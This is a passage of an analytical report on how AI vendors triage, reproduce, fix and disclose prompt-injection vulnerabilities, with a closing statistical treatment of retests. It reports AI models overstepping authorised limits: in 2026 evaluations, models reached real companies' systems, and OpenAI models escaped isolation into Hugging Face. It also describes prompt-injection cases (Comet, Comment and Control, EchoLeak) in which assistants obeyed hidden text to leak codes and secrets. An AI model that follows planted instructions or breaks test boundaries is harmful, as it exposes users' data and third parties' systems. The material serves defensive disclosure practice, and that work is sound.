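Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed the text of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In Brave's demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a Reddit discussion that contains an attacker's hidden comment. Following the comment's instructions, the assistant looks up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, triggers a one-time login code, reads the code in the user's open Gmail account and posts the address and code in the discussion. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account without any further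 action by the user.

Brave's timeline, all from 2025, runs as follows:

- **25 July:** Brave finds the vulnerability and reports it to Perplexity.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave tests again, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details.
- **11 August:** Brave gives one week's notice that it will publish.
- **13 August:** Brave's final test suggests that the fix now works.
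- **20 August:** Brave publishes. It later adds an undated update saying that Perplexity still has not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that it has reported the problem again.

Perplexity's fix within two days was fast, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. Without that retest, Perplexity might have considered the matter closed on 27 July. The process failed at the second retest. Brave concluded on 13 August that the vulnerability "appears to be patched" and published a description of the attack a week later. Only then, when anyone could read how the attack worked, did Brave find that the problem remained.

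Perplexity told journalists in August that it had fixed the vulnerability and had worked directly with Brave to do so. In its update, Brave disputed that the vulnerability was fixed. The two companies may have been describing different things, since Perplexity could have blocked the Reddit demonstration while Comet still obeyed other text on other pages. Neither company published the number of attempts, the wording it tested or the version of Comet involved, so an outsider can't settle the disagreement.

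Brave's account needs careful reading because Brave gains if people distrust Comet, and it uses the post to tell readers that it is building a safer alternative. But Brave reported the problem privately, gave notice before publishing and said that its test suggested the fix had worked. A company that only wanted to embarrass a rival would probably have left out that test result. Brave's claim that the attack worked in July is credible because, according to Brave's timeline, Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability and tried to fix it. The later claim, in the update, is weaker because Brave gave no details. It had a good reason to withhold them if the hole was still open, but without them readers have to rely on Brave's word.

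Brave also proposed more lasting repairs. A browser could ask the user before any sensitive action, such as sending an email, and could keep the assistant's powers switched off during ordinary browsing. An assistant that only summarises a discussion doesn't need to open the user's email. These limits would help even if the model still confused a page's text with the user's request. Brave's timeline gives the dates of the fixes but not what changed, so it doesn't show whether Perplexity adopted any of these proposals.

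### "Comment and Control"

In the third case, Aonan Guan took the same idea to three vendors and got three different responses. Guan, who worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University for part of the project, tested AI agents that help programmers on GitHub, a service for storing and developing software. Guan published the results on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*.

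The agents run in GitHub Actions, which runs jobs automatically when something happens in a project. When someone proposes a change to the code (a pull request) or describes a problem (an issue), the agent starts work and reads what that person wrote. It can also run commands and has access to secrets, such as the keys that let it use a paid AI model or alter the project. Guan wrote titles, issues and comments that made the agents reveal those secrets in places where an attacker could collect them.

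With two of the agents, the job starts automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a victim to ask for anything. Exposure still depends on the project's settings. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, but some projects override this. A vendor that receives such a report therefore has to find out which configurations are exposed before it can tell customers who is at risk.

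**Anthropic** received its report in October 2025, the same month as Rehberger's. The affected tool, Claude Code Security Review, checks proposed code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens and found that it could. In November it paid Guan $100 and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. This was good triage because the analyst looked for the worst plausible result, not just the one in the report.

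Anthropic blocked only the system command that the demonstration had used, and added security advice to its documentation. It also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That warning is useful to customers, because a project can respond by running the tool only on code from people it trusts. But it is a poor reason to leave the tool's other powers in place, because a tool that reviews proposed changes will read text from strangers in many projects, and Anthropic itself had rated the result as critical.

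Guan argues that an attacker could get the same information with a different command. This is plausible given how many commands remained available, but he hasn't demonstrated it. He told SecurityWeek, for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. He would prefer to allow only the few tools a reviewer needs and block everything else.

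**Google** paid $1,337 for the report on its Gemini CLI Action, which had posted its own access key in a public comment. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding protective instructions to the system prompt. The agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who finds wording that gets past those instructions can reach everything the first attack could.

**GitHub**, which Microsoft owns, initially closed the report on its Copilot agent, saying that the behaviour was a known issue without significant security risk and that it couldn't reproduce it. This agent had more protection than the others. GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which commands ran, scanned the agent's changes for leaked keys, and restricted its network connections, but Guan had got past all three protections. The attack still needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person could not see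 the hidden part of the text.

Guan renewed his argument with a list, extracted from GitHub's software, of the secrets it was supposed to hide. The list showed that the designers had meant to prevent exactly this kind of leak. Under the CVE Program's definition, he had found the implicit security policy that the attack violated. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. In its final reply, GitHub called the exposure an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions. It marked the report as resolved, but the reply doesn't describe a completed fix.

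The payments are a poor indicator of severity. Anthropic paid the least, for a vulnerability whose severity it rated 9.4, and GitHub paid five times that amount for one it had first dismissed.

### The missing identifiers

The Next Web reported that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory when the story appeared. For two of the tools, this could leave customers exposed. A project can pin a GitHub action, which keeps it on one chosen version until someone changes it. The owners of a project pinned to an old version of Anthropic's tool would not get the fix automatically. Their scanners would have no identifier to look for, and the owners would have to notice a change in the documentation.

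The omission matters less when the vendor updates a service for everyone, as with Cowork's proxy or much of GitHub's Copilot agent. But customers may still want to know whether they were exposed before the update. For example, a project that had assigned issues filed by outsiders to Copilot might decide to replace its keys.

The Next Web suggests that vendors lack an established framework for disclosing such problems because the weakness comes from the model's behaviour and the repairs are only partial. This explains some hesitation, but not why Anthropic handled other vulnerabilities in its coding products differently. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described flaws in Claude Code that let an untrusted project run commands and steal access keys. Those flaws received the identifiers CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, and the researchers published in February after working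 with Anthropic's security team.

The difference could be that these were conventional programming errors. Anthropic says that in several reported cases, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. The fix was to ask first, which an engineer can finish and test. No comparable fix exists for a model that sometimes follows instructions in hidden text, so the vendor may be reluctant to publish a notice that implies there is one.

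That explanation doesn't cover every case either. In March 2026 Anthropic fixed a flaw that let attackers get around Claude Code's sandbox restrictions, also a conventional kind of problem. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic reportedly assigned the flaw no identifier and left it out of the release notes. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before the researchers reported it, but customers with older versions needed the update either way.

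### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft had already shown in June 2025 that a prompt injection flaw could be given an ordinary vulnerability identifier, when it assigned one to EchoLeak, the crafted-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. If Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while searching for an answer to an employee's question, it could include confidential material in a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically. The employee didn't have to click anything or even open the email.

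The data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot's protections trusted, much as Claude's uploads later left through Anthropic's own API. Both companies had restricted outside connections but overlooked what an attacker could do through an approved one.

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Fortune that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. He thought five months was a long time, but said the type of vulnerability was new and Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing.

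Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, and Aim released its research the same day. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. In 2024 it had begun issuing identifiers for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act, which probably made the decision to publish this one easier.

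Of the four cases, EchoLeak had the best disclosure to customers, in both content and timing. By the time the details of the attack came out, customers had an identifier for the problem, a severity rating, and a statement that the repair was finished. A security team could record the identifier and ask Microsoft about it. Microsoft could provide all of this without claiming that Copilot would never again obey hidden text.

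Less reassuringly, Microsoft's customers used a vulnerable assistant for about five months without knowing it, whereas Brave's readers learned of the Comet problem after 26 days. Waiting to disclose the flaw was reasonable if nobody else had found the attack, but customers could not weigh the risk that someone had for themselves. Microsoft's statement that no one was affected depends on its own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

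Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub look inconsistent in how they handled these vulnerabilities. The one in Microsoft's Copilot for office work received an identifier in June 2025, but the one in GitHub's Copilot for programmers had none when Guan published ten months later. The companies have separate security teams and the products work differently, but customers of both had to deal with the theft of confidential information through hidden text.

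### The cases by step

The public record mostly covers the steps that reporters can see. None of the vendors has described how it stored the original report or who was responsible for it, so the table leaves out those two steps. The table treats accepting a report and reproducing it as separate steps because two of the cases went wrong at acceptance.

| Step | Claude's file upload | Comet | Comment and Control | EchoLeak |
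|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop claims in doubt | No withdrawal on record; Anthropic relied on warnings to users | No withdrawal on record | Anthropic added security advice to its documentation | No withdrawal on record |
| Accept the report | Failed at first; reversed after five days | Held; Perplexity acknowledged it in two days | Held at Anthropic and Google; GitHub closed the report, then reopened it | Held |
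| Reproduce | No test on record before the closure | Brave retested after each fix | GitHub could not reproduce it; Guan supplied evidence from its software | Microsoft found further problems in May |
| Fix | Held in Cowork by May 2026; date not public | First fix failed; Brave disputes the second | One command blocked at Anthropic; new instructions at Google; GitHub still exploring restrictions | First attempt incomplete; server-side repair finished before publication |
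| Check later versions | Failed; the route worked in Cowork | Failed; Brave found this kind of attack still working | No full test of Anthropic's fix by Guan | No regression case on record |
| State publicly | Detailed account in May 2026 | Perplexity said fixed; Brave disagreed | No identifier or advisory at publication | Identifier and research published together |

Companies with very different disclosure habits had trouble reproducing and fixing the vulnerabilities. Perplexity acted in two days and Microsoft took months, but both had to revise an inadequate first fix. The fastest vendor was therefore not necessarily the first to protect its customers, and vendors should expect to test and repair more than once.

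Four cases can't show how common these outcomes are. Reporters choose what to publish, and a dismissed report makes a better story than a vulnerability that the vendor quietly fixed in a week. If a vendor handles 95 of 100 reports well and the other five reporters write angry posts, the public sees only the five failures. Public accounts can also understate the problems, because a reporter who accepts a bounty may agree to stay silent, and one who gives up after a rejection may never write anything.

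Commercial motives affect the selection too. Brave sells a rival product, and PromptArmor and Aim Security both benefit when companies worry about AI attacks. Their demonstrations can still be accurate, but these firms have more reason to study famous products than a small company's mail assistant. Vendors also choose which of their own failures to describe, as Anthropic did in May.

None of the published accounts of these four cases gives the number of reports the vendor received in total, how many it rejected and later reopened, how long the repairs took, or how many of the repaired problems came back. Outsiders would need those figures from each vendor to estimate how often reports go wrong.

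## Permission to reproduce a report, and tests that went beyond it

A company's own engineer can do harm by repeating an attack. Suppose an email leaked a customer's payslip, and an engineer at the mail vendor uses the same email to repeat the attack in that customer's mailbox. If the attack works, another private file goes to the attacker. The engineer may have access to the mailbox for repair work, but the customer never agreed to let it be used for testing.

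An attack on the vendor's assistant can also involve systems that belong to other companies. Each attempt to reproduce it sends hostile text to the supplier's model through the vendor's account. If the supplier's rules forbid such text, the supplier may suspend the account, which would switch off the assistant for every customer. If the assistant can also update a partner's calendar service or open links, an attempt may affect the partner's data or a stranger's website.

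The vendor can authorise tests of its own product and test accounts. If a test could affect anything else, the vendor needs the owner's permission or a test environment that keeps the attack from reaching it. A test environment is a separate copy of the product with its own accounts, data and network connections.

### What the law counts as permission

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by going beyond the access one has, and some victims can also sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence. Under that Act, people have authorisation if they are entitled to control access to the data or have consent from someone who is. In any country, a tester can ask who controls the system and whether they have agreed to the test.

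In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges under the federal computer crime law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy protects outside researchers from federal prosecution for as long as the department keeps it. It doesn't stop companies from suing, or states such as California from prosecuting under their own computer crime laws.

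Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's wording doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. It probably covers the mail report, because a leak of private files is a conventional security problem, but it might not cover a study of whether the assistant writes ruder replies to some customers.

Copyright law adds another restriction. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software, and the Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian kept the exemption for conventional security research but refused one for research on bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Librarian reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, including their ability to suspend accounts,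 which an exemption would not change.

Companies' terms of service were a large part of the problem. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that leading generative AI companies' terms prohibited safety research, under threat of bans or legal action. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI summarised an assessment of seven top developers and concluded that their policies often discouraged outside research. A vendor can fix this part of the problem itself, because it writes the terms.

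### What a safe harbour can promise

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to waive terms of service that would interfere with good-faith research. It also promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections on the system. If someone else sues them, the organisation will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

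To qualify, researchers must design their work to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. The statement lists conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data or copying the system to build a competitor. It covers "unintended outcomes" as well as vulnerabilities, so it could protect researchers who study rude replies.

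The statement applies only to systems that the organisation owns or controls. The mail vendor controls the assistant, but the model belongs to the supplier, which has promised the reporter nothing. A reporter who sees a safe harbour badge on the vendor's page may assume that it protects her from both companies. The vendor should ask the supplier to accept reasonable security tests made through the assistant, then state in its disclosure policy what the supplier has agreed to.

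Adopting a safe harbour also doesn't change which reports are in scope, as HackerOne tells programme owners. A vendor could therefore display a safe harbour badge and still exclude prompt injection. Reporters need to read the safe harbour and the scope together, and vendors should check that the two are consistent.

GitHub has its own safe harbour, which treats research that follows its bounty policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other computer laws, and waives DMCA claims. GitHub warns that it cannot bind third parties and will not defend or compensate a researcher if one of them sues. It tells researchers to ask first if in doubt.

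The two companies disagree about who decides what counts as good faith. GitHub reserves that decision for itself, though it gives significant weight to whether the researcher asked beforehand. HackerOne argues that an organisation should not decide alone or withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. GitHub's rule makes it easier to act against someone who steals data and then claims to be a researcher, but it gives honest reporters less certainty because the company judging them may be embarrassed by their report. HackerOne's approach seems better for the mail vendor, because theft for profit falls outside the definition anyway.

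The details of a safe harbour can matter a great deal for prompt injection. IBM does not authorise tests that compromise or exfiltrate data (take it out of a system). This is sensible for customers' data, but read strictly, it might exclude the mail report, whose purpose was to show a file leaving the mailbox. The mail vendor's policy should explicitly allow reporters to move made-up files between their own accounts.

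A report may also have to go to the model supplier, and the reporter may worry about how the supplier will react. Before sharing a report's content with an affected third party, GitHub notifies the researcher and gets the third party's written commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. The mail vendor could do the same, but it should get the supplier's commitment when it signs the supply contract. Otherwise lawyers may spend a week on the wording while the supplier knows nothing about the flaw.

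HackerOne also suggests that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. A vendor shouldn't rely on this if a reporter has opened a stranger's letter, because that is still a personal data breach under the GDPR. HackerOne sells bounty programmes and has an interest in wide adoption of its AI safe harbour. It offers no figures on whether the safe harbour has brought in more reports or prevented any lawsuits.

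### A written authorisation for the mail assistant

The vendor's own testers need something more specific than a safe harbour: a written authorisation that tells named people exactly what they may do. For report MA-041, it could fit on one page:

| Part | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Two named engineers from the model team | If something odd appears in the logs, staff know whom to ask. |
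| Accounts | One customer account and one outside account, both new | New accounts contain no real mail or contacts. |
| Systems | A test copy of website version 8.4 with system prompt 31, and the supplier's model of 14 September, with the supplier's written consent | The test has to match the reported conditions. |
| Time window | 6 October, 09:00, to 7 October, 17:00 UTC | Security staff can treat the same activity at any other time as an attack. |
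| Allowed actions | Send the stored email, request a summary, and let the assistant open and send the dummy file, up to an agreed number of attempts | Testers who want to try another tool or a new attack need fresh approval. |
| Data | Invented messages and a dummy PDF containing a unique code | A leak would harm nobody, and staff can search for the code to see where the file went. |
| Receiving address | A mailbox on a separate domain that the vendor owns, with forwarding and automatic replies off | The file stays under the vendor's control even if the attack succeeds. |
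| Network limits | Connections only to the supplier's API and the receiving mail server | The test cannot reach a stranger, even by mistake. |
| Stop conditions | Real personal data appears; the test copy contacts an unlisted address; logging fails; the supplier objects | Testers don't have to debate whether a surprise is serious enough. |
| Contact | The report owner and a deputy, with phone numbers | Someone with the power to switch off the test copy is always available. |

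Testers need the test copy partly because of Monday's block on the live service. A tester who tried the attack there on Tuesday would see no file leave and might conclude that the reporter was wrong. The copy needs the old settings first, to check the report, and then the new ones, to check the block.

Using a receiving address on a separate domain that the vendor owns avoids two problems. The assistant may treat an address on the vendor's normal domain as a colleague's and apply different rules, and an address the tester invents may belong to a real person. For companies named in the dummy messages, the tester can use addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing and nobody can register.

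The vendor should block all other connections even when the test involves only one email, because hidden text can lead an assistant to use any tool it has, and the testers can't predict every result. The vendor should also restrict the connection to the supplier's API to its own access key. Claude's file upload showed that an attacker can take data out through an approved service by using a different key.

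The report owner signs the authorisation after the mail team has agreed to the use of its software and someone has attached the supplier's consent. This needn't take long, since most entries will be the same for every report and the vendor can prepare a form in advance. If the supplier is slow to reply, the testers can begin with the parts that do not use the model. For example, they can call the sending tool directly in the test copy to check whether it will send a file to an unknown address without asking the customer. If it does, they have confirmed the weakness the mail team has to repair.

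If the vendor wants the original reporter to check a fix, it can name her in the authorisation and give her an account on the test copy. She then has clear permission, and the vendor doesn't have to leave the live service vulnerable for her.

After tests of its models went wrong in the summer of 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it settles many of the same points with outside testers. Its list includes scope, internet access, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, stop conditions and who to alert when something happens. The list supports the choice of entries, though OpenAI produced it in response to failures, not by comparing tests with and without such agreements.

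### Asking the reporter for more proof

An analyst who doubts a report may ask the reporter whether the attack works on a real customer. The reporter could reasonably take that question as permission to try. The vendor would then have encouraged someone to read a customer's private mail, which it may have no right to allow.

It is safer if the vendor first asks the reporter for any missing facts it can check against its logs. If it still needs another demonstration, it can ask her to use only her own accounts and a made-up file, and to send the file to an address the vendor provides.

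Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, limits researchers to actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. For the mail assistant, one dummy file in an outside mailbox is enough proof. The vendor still has to find out how much worse the attack could get, but its own testers can do that on the test copy by filling a mailbox with invented contracts and password reset emails. If a vendor asks a reporter how far an attack can go, as Anthropic asked Guan about access tokens, it should limit the question to the reporter's own test project.

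The vendor's message might read:

> Thank you for the report. Please don't test on any account that isn't yours, and don't open any more files. If you have already seen someone else's data, please tell us roughly when you saw it and what kind of data it was, but don't send it to us. Keep it private until we contact you about deleting it. We'll continue the tests on our own systems.

The vendor asks the reporter to wait before deleting anything because it may first need to identify the person whose data leaked. It can often do this from its own logs if it knows when the leak happened. It should then ask her to delete her copy and confirm that she has. A vendor that demands the stolen file as proof creates another copy of someone's private data and gives the reporter a reason to keep hers.

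### When approved tests reached real organisations

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that approved tests of their models had reached organisations that knew nothing about the tests. The tests were meant to evaluate the models' hacking abilities, not to reproduce security reports. They are still relevant because reproducing a report also depends on a written boundary, a test environment and people to notice if the test goes outside the boundary.

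Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. Anthropic had authorised attacks within environments run by Irregular, a security testing company. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could search.

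Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and in the most serious incident the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. When it published, it had made contact with only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

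The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July. It then acted quickly. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In its own account, Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner, which gives some support to this criticism.

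The first review was also incomplete. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic had missed a set of test sessions. When it reviewed them in August, it found another incident, from January. The mail vendor could make the same mistake when it searches its logs for victims, so its report owner should record which logs were searched and which were not.

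Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains part of the cause. Irregular's staff had invented a company as the target of one exercise, without realising that its name matched a real domain. They normally check for such overlaps, but they missed this one because the domain was not well known. The instructions gave the simulated target's addresses inside Irregular's network, but internet access was switched on and nothing prevented a model from reaching the real company.

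Irregular traces the later disclosures by its other customers to the same underlying issue, which it says came from a single test scenario. But in Anthropic's account, each of the three incidents involved a different scenario, so the clashing name can explain only one of them. The open internet connection was common to all three and is the more important cause. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that Irregular's post left key questions unanswered, including the total number of incidents.

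**OpenAI** learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had been involved, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. OpenAI had also authorised attacks only within a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but a model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards. When OpenAI published on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data.

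**Meta** gave the least detail. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given one of Meta's models internet access. The model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. According to Fortune (2026), The Information, a news site, first reported the incident, and Meta then confirmed it. Meta declined to give NPR (2026) more details, so outsiders can't check how far the test went or what Meta changed afterwards.

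**Google** confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the case. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* says Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew. Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* reports that she also said Google had worked with its testing partner on changes to the process.

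Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It is good that the model stopped, but it stopped only after the network boundary had failed and it had entered systems without their owners' permission.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the four companies' announcements looked like separate escapes but mostly described one supplier's problem. This correction is useful for anyone counting incidents, but the companies are still responsible because each had tests run on its behalf in an environment connected to the internet. The mail vendor would also be responsible for the tests if it hired an outside firm to reproduce the report. It should ask that firm to show that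 the limits work, not just to sign a document listing them.

Two other cases from July had different causes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It authorised attacks only on a simulated network and named several systems as off limits. According to OpenAI, AISI found 19 events that went beyond this scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI thinks one cause may have been that it hadn't told the models how they could use the open internet. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

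AISI knew its test was online and found the problem in three days, while Anthropic believed its tests were offline and took about three months to find the first incidents. The comparison isn't exact, because AISI ran its own environment and the events were different, but people are unlikely to monitor a connection they don't think exists.

In the last case, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that was meant to be isolated and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took a week to detect the attack, according to Business Today. Irregular's environments had an open connection to the internet, whereas OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Checking the settings before the test would probably have caught Irregular's mistake but might have missed that vulnerability, so monitoring is also needed.

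The companies have since tightened their tests. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused external evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards. Anthropic set rules for outside testers and temporarily moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It has also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests so that it can check later models for the same failure. Irregular plans to check fictional names again before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the first check. None of the companies has published results showing how well these changes work.

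Irregular puts the rate of these incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, so someone who watched 1,000 runs would probably have seen nothing wrong. A single attempt to load an outside website from the test machine could have revealed the open connection. Before the first attempt on the mail assistant, the testers should therefore try to open a public website that the vendor owns and to send a message to a vendor mailbox that isn't on the authorised list. Both attempts should fail. The testers should repeat the check after any change to the test copy, and compare its outgoing connections with the list at the end of each day.

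## What experiments show about reproduction, fixes and regression cases

The reporter's attack on the mail assistant worked in three of ten attempts. If the vendor's testers rebuild her conditions exactly and try ten times, the attack may work three times, six times or not at all. Both when they check the report and when they check the fix, they need to know how many failed attempts in a row would be good evidence that the attack doesn't work.

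### Why the same email gives different results

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should give the same answer every time.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a freely available model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

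The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so a tester's result can depend on how busy the supplier's server is. The difference is tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and every later token depends on that choice.

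When Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the answers, all 1,000 were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. For the mail assistant, only the model supplier could make this change. It would help engineers replay a failure exactly, but it wouldn't protect customers, because an attacker can change a word of the email and may get a different result.

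A supplier's updates to a hosted model can also change the results. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured this effect on an ordinary task, detecting toxic comments. They compared five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, counted each pairing of an older model with a newer one as an update, and tried four prompts on two sets of comments. Accuracy fell in 59 per cent of the 80 resulting cases. About 11 per cent of individual answers went from right to wrong, and this usually happened to some answers even when overall accuracy rose.

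In nearly two-thirds of those reversals, a model gave the same answer to the input in all 20 trial runs. These models are old and nobody was attacking them, but the result is a reason not to rely on a long clean record. Even if the mail assistant ignores the hidden paragraph 300 times on one version of the model, the vendor still has to test the next version.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026) gave an automated attacker up to 150 tries in each of 100 scenarios, with Google's protections outside the model switched off. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted this attacker in 17 scenarios, version 3.7 in 79 and version 3.8 in 76. The first update made a large difference, but a test of this size can't show whether the second had any effect.

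### How many attempts are enough

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the attack works 5 per cent of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, chance of missing it.

| True success rate | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
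|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The reporter's three successes in ten attempts are only a rough guide to how often the attack works. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, because a rate outside this range would rarely produce that result. At the low end of the range, the mail vendor's testers need about 44 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack work, compared with nine if the rate is 30 per cent.

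The same formula applies after a fix. If 60 attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 4.9 per cent. At a true rate of 4.9 per cent, all 60 would fail only one time in 20. If 300 attempts all fail, the bound falls to about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the bound.

Even a 1 per cent success rate is high for a product that anyone can email. An attacker who tries 100 times at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If 10,000 customers each receive one hostile email and ask for a summary, about 100 of them lose a file. Sixty clean runs are compatible with nearly 500 such losses, even though that many runs may sound thorough to a manager.

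A clean retest can also be luck. If the true original success rate was 7 per cent, ten attempts would all fail about half the time even without a fix. The testers should therefore run the old settings alongside the new ones. If the old settings give 80 successes in 300 attempts and the new ones give none in 300, the change has clearly had an effect.

Sixty runs of one email at temperature 0 may not be independent. All 1,000 of the Thinking Machines answers were the same for their first 102 tokens. If the assistant chooses a tool call that early, all 60 runs may repeat a single decision, and the testers would have something closer to one result than to 60.

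A rate of 5 per cent can also describe two different attacks. Every wording of the hidden paragraph might work one time in 20, or one wording in 20 might work every time. The second is worse, because an attacker who finds the right wording can use it on everybody. Testers should spread their attempts over several wordings, mailboxes and times of day, and report the results for each wording as well as the total. Even then, the bound applies only to emails like the ones they tried, and an attacker will look for one that is different.

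### When "could not reproduce" is a reason to close

Failed attacks count as evidence only if the test could have shown a success. To check this, the testers, acting as the customer, can first ask the assistant on the test copy to send the dummy file to the outside mailbox. If the file doesn't arrive, something in the set-up is broken, and the testers can't count the failed attacks as evidence.

The number of attempts should depend on how much damage the attack could do. For an attack that makes the assistant write a rude summary, 20 attempts without a success might be enough, since they put an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the attack's success rate. For one that sends out private files, the vendor should want to rule out a success rate of 1 per cent, which takes about 300 attempts. Each attempt is one email summary, so 300 attempts cost what the supplier normally charges for 300 customer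 requests.

Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of a vendor that closes reports this way. Cattell and colleagues warn that vendors might reject valid reports on statistical grounds that nobody else can verify. To address this, the vendor can tell the reporter how many attempts it made, on which versions and dates, and ask her how its tests differed from hers. She may notice at once, for example, that the testers put the hidden text in the wrong part of the email.

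If the supplier has withdrawn the model version that the reporter used, the vendor should write "could not test under the reported conditions" and should not close the report for that reason.

"Could not reproduce" is therefore a good reason to close a report when the test copy matched the reported conditions, the set-up could detect a success, there were enough attempts to rule out any success rate that would matter, and neither the logs nor the reporter's reply supports the claim. The mail report does not meet these conditions because the logs and a direct call to the sending tool can confirm the weakness. The tool would need repair even if the model ignored the hidden paragraph 300 times.

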